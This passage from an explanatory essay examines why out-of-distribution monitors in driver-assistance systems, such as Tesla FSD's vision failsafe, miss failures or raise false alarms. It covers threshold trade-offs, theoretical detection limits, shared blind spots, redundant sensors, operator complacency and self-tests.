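The remaining alarms would also come later. Suppose thickening dust raises the score by one standard deviation every second. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% requires raising the threshold by about 1.4 standard deviations, which delays the alarm by 1.4 seconds. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), the car travels another 42 metres in that time. A higher threshold can therefore delay a useful warning until just before impact, even though the monitor still detects the problem. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether this happened in the nine crashes.

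In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla about this trade-off, requesting details of every change the company had made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, including any effect on misses. Regulators have also had to consider complaints of unexpected braking, and false detections are one possible cause. On the day NHTSA sent the letter, it closed a separate investigation of such braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing the low hazard it had found, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

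Tesla's software updates have addressed both missed failures and false alarms. Some reduced how often cars failed to notice snow or condensation on their cameras, according to *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026), which concerns a feature for moving a parked car remotely. A later release kept FSD in control during temporary degradations to avoid "unnecessary disengagements", according to a copy of the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5*. That change is sensible if FSD recovers, but otherwise the driver may lose a warning or an early handover they needed.

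Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe was a similar compromise between needless braking and a late response.

A better detector, unlike a different threshold, can reduce both missed failures and false alarms. More informative sensors and evidence gathered over many frames help separate the two bell curves, but there are limits to how far any detector can separate them.

### What no detector can guarantee

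Take any set of images, and compare the share of familiar images that fall in it with the share of unfamiliar ones. The largest gap for any possible set is called the total variation distance, V. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A detector's alarms also correspond to a set of images, namely those that it flags, so

D − F ≤ V.

If the total variation distance between the distributions of clear and lightly foggy images is 0.3, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate can catch at most 31% of foggy images, whatever method it uses. Watching for longer can raise this limit because small differences in each frame add up.

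When two situations give exactly the same sensor readings, as deep water and wet asphalt might, V is 0. A sensor that measures depth might fix this, but more data or a bigger network won't.

Even if V is large, engineers have to know what to measure. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate accepts 99% of familiar inputs, and a shift that produces only inputs like these will never set it off. In the earlier example of a city with more pedestrians, each image may look ordinary, and a detector that judges images one by one will accept them all. A monitor that counts pedestrians over a week could detect the change, but engineers would first have to think of counting them.

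Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They showed that no algorithm that learns only from familiar examples, however many it has, can come close to its model type's best possible performance for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. This holds for any useful type of model. One obstacle is that the two distributions can overlap. When an input could come from either, the best decision depends on how common that input is in the unfamiliar distribution, which can't be learned from the training data.

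Fang and colleagues also proved that OOD detection can be learned under narrower conditions, such as when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, only finitely many inputs exist and the model is flexible enough to represent any division between them. Real detectors work because engineers make assumptions about which changes matter, and fog or a new kind of object often fits those assumptions. The impossibility result rules out only a detector that works for every change without such assumptions. A maker who advertises a monitor for "unknown unknowns" should say what sort of change they assumed.

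### When the monitor has the same gap as the system

A monitor adds little protection if it fails in the same conditions as the system, and the overall detection rate can hide this. Suppose driving software fails 100 times, 80 of them in fog and 20 in dust. Engineers trained both the software and its monitor on data with plenty of fog and no dust. The monitor catches 95% of the failures in fog but only 10% of those in dust, so it misses 4 in fog and 18 in dust. Its detection rate across all 100 failures is 78%, but a test set drawn from the same data as the training set would show 95%.

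Tesla's monitor may have had such a gap, though the evidence is indirect. NHTSA asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the training data for two versions of what Tesla calls its "vision failsafe", which suggests that both versions were learned from examples. The crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead and gave no timely warning could reflect a weakness shared by the driving system and its monitor, or separate errors that happened to coincide. Investigators were likely to find both failures in a crash either way.

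The ensemble of guard models described earlier, which did no better than a single one, shows the same problem more clearly.

Using a different type of sensor is the most direct remedy. Radar uses much longer waves than visible light, so fog, dust and glare affect it far less. NHTSA has asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document isn't public, and its title could refer to anything from a single test to a general argument for keeping radar.

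Engineers can combine two monitors so that either can raise the alarm or so that both must agree. Suppose each has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and their errors are unrelated. If either can raise the alarm, together they detect 99.75% of unfamiliar minutes, but the false alarm rate almost doubles to 1.99%. If both must agree, the detection rate falls to about 90% and the false alarm rate to 0.01%. At the earlier base rate of 1 unfamiliar minute in 10,000, nearly half of the alarms would then be correct, compared with one in 106 for a single monitor.

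This improvement depends on the errors being unrelated. Heavy spray might affect a camera and a radar at once, and a single program that interprets both sensors could introduce its own mistake. Extra sensors also add false detections. Radar can reflect strongly from a metal sign or bridge, which gives the software more chances to brake unnecessarily. Tesla instead tries to get more from its cameras. In April 2025 it said a technique it calls direct photon counting removed the effect of glare, and NHTSA has asked for the tests behind that claim.

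Engineers can get some protection without a second sensor by testing the monitor on conditions deliberately left out of its training data and reporting the detection rate for each condition separately. In the example above, this would have exposed the monitor's weakness in dust, if someone had thought to collect dusty images.

### Who notices when the alarm fails?

Bainbridge points out that someone must notice when an alarm stops working, but this is hard because a working alarm is also silent when nothing is wrong. An operator who has driven for months without a warning can't tell from the silence whether the alarm still works.

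The automation in the 1993 complacency experiment was a monitor, and when its reliability was constant, participants caught only a third of the malfunctions it missed. A car's visibility monitor could have the same effect, because drivers may reasonably assume that the car would warn them if its cameras couldn't see well.

Suppose an operator catches half of all failures without a monitor, but relaxes when one is added and catches only a third of the failures the monitor misses.

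| | Caught by the monitor | Caught by the operator | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Monitor in familiar kinds of failure | 90 | 3 | 7 |
| Same monitor in an unfamiliar kind | 10 | 30 | 60 |

The monitor helps a lot with familiar kinds of failure, even though the operator trusts it too much. It does harm only with the kinds it catches less than a quarter of the time. Its overall effect on safety depends on how common those kinds are and how much operators relax. The 1993 participants were watching a simulated aircraft's systems, and nobody has measured the equivalent figure for Tesla drivers in fog.

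Regular tests can reveal that an alarm has stopped working. If a monitor breaks on average once in 1,000 days and a test every T days always reveals the fault, the monitor is broken for about T/2,000 of the time. That is about 1.5% with monthly tests and 0.05% with daily tests. A car could run this test each time it starts by feeding a recording of thick fog to the monitor and checking that the warning appears.

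But passing that test shows only that the monitor can recognise that recording, so a monitor that has never learned to recognise dust will still pass every morning. The recordings should therefore be varied. They should also be real, because the earlier test of pretrained vision models showed that artificial rain can be much easier to detect than real rain.

Graded warnings address a different weakness, the need to choose between an alarm and silence. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested alarms that used colours or spoken phrases to show how likely a problem was. Participants tracked a target while watching a display of numbers for signals. They used the extra information from the graded alarms in their decisions, and the alarms could help them divide their attention between tasks. The experiment didn't involve driving or very rare events.

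A car can also vary the strength of its response. Acting on an alarm that is right once in 106 times is worthwhile if the harm prevented is more than 105 times the harm caused by acting needlessly. Slowing slightly for a few seconds could meet that condition, but braking hard on a motorway might not. Tesla appears to have adopted a mild response. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9*, the car can apply stricter checks on the driver's attention when camera visibility is poor. This gives the driver a reason to look up before the cameras become unusable, and a false alarm leads only to an unneeded glance at the road. However, none of these responses begins if the monitor never detects the dust.
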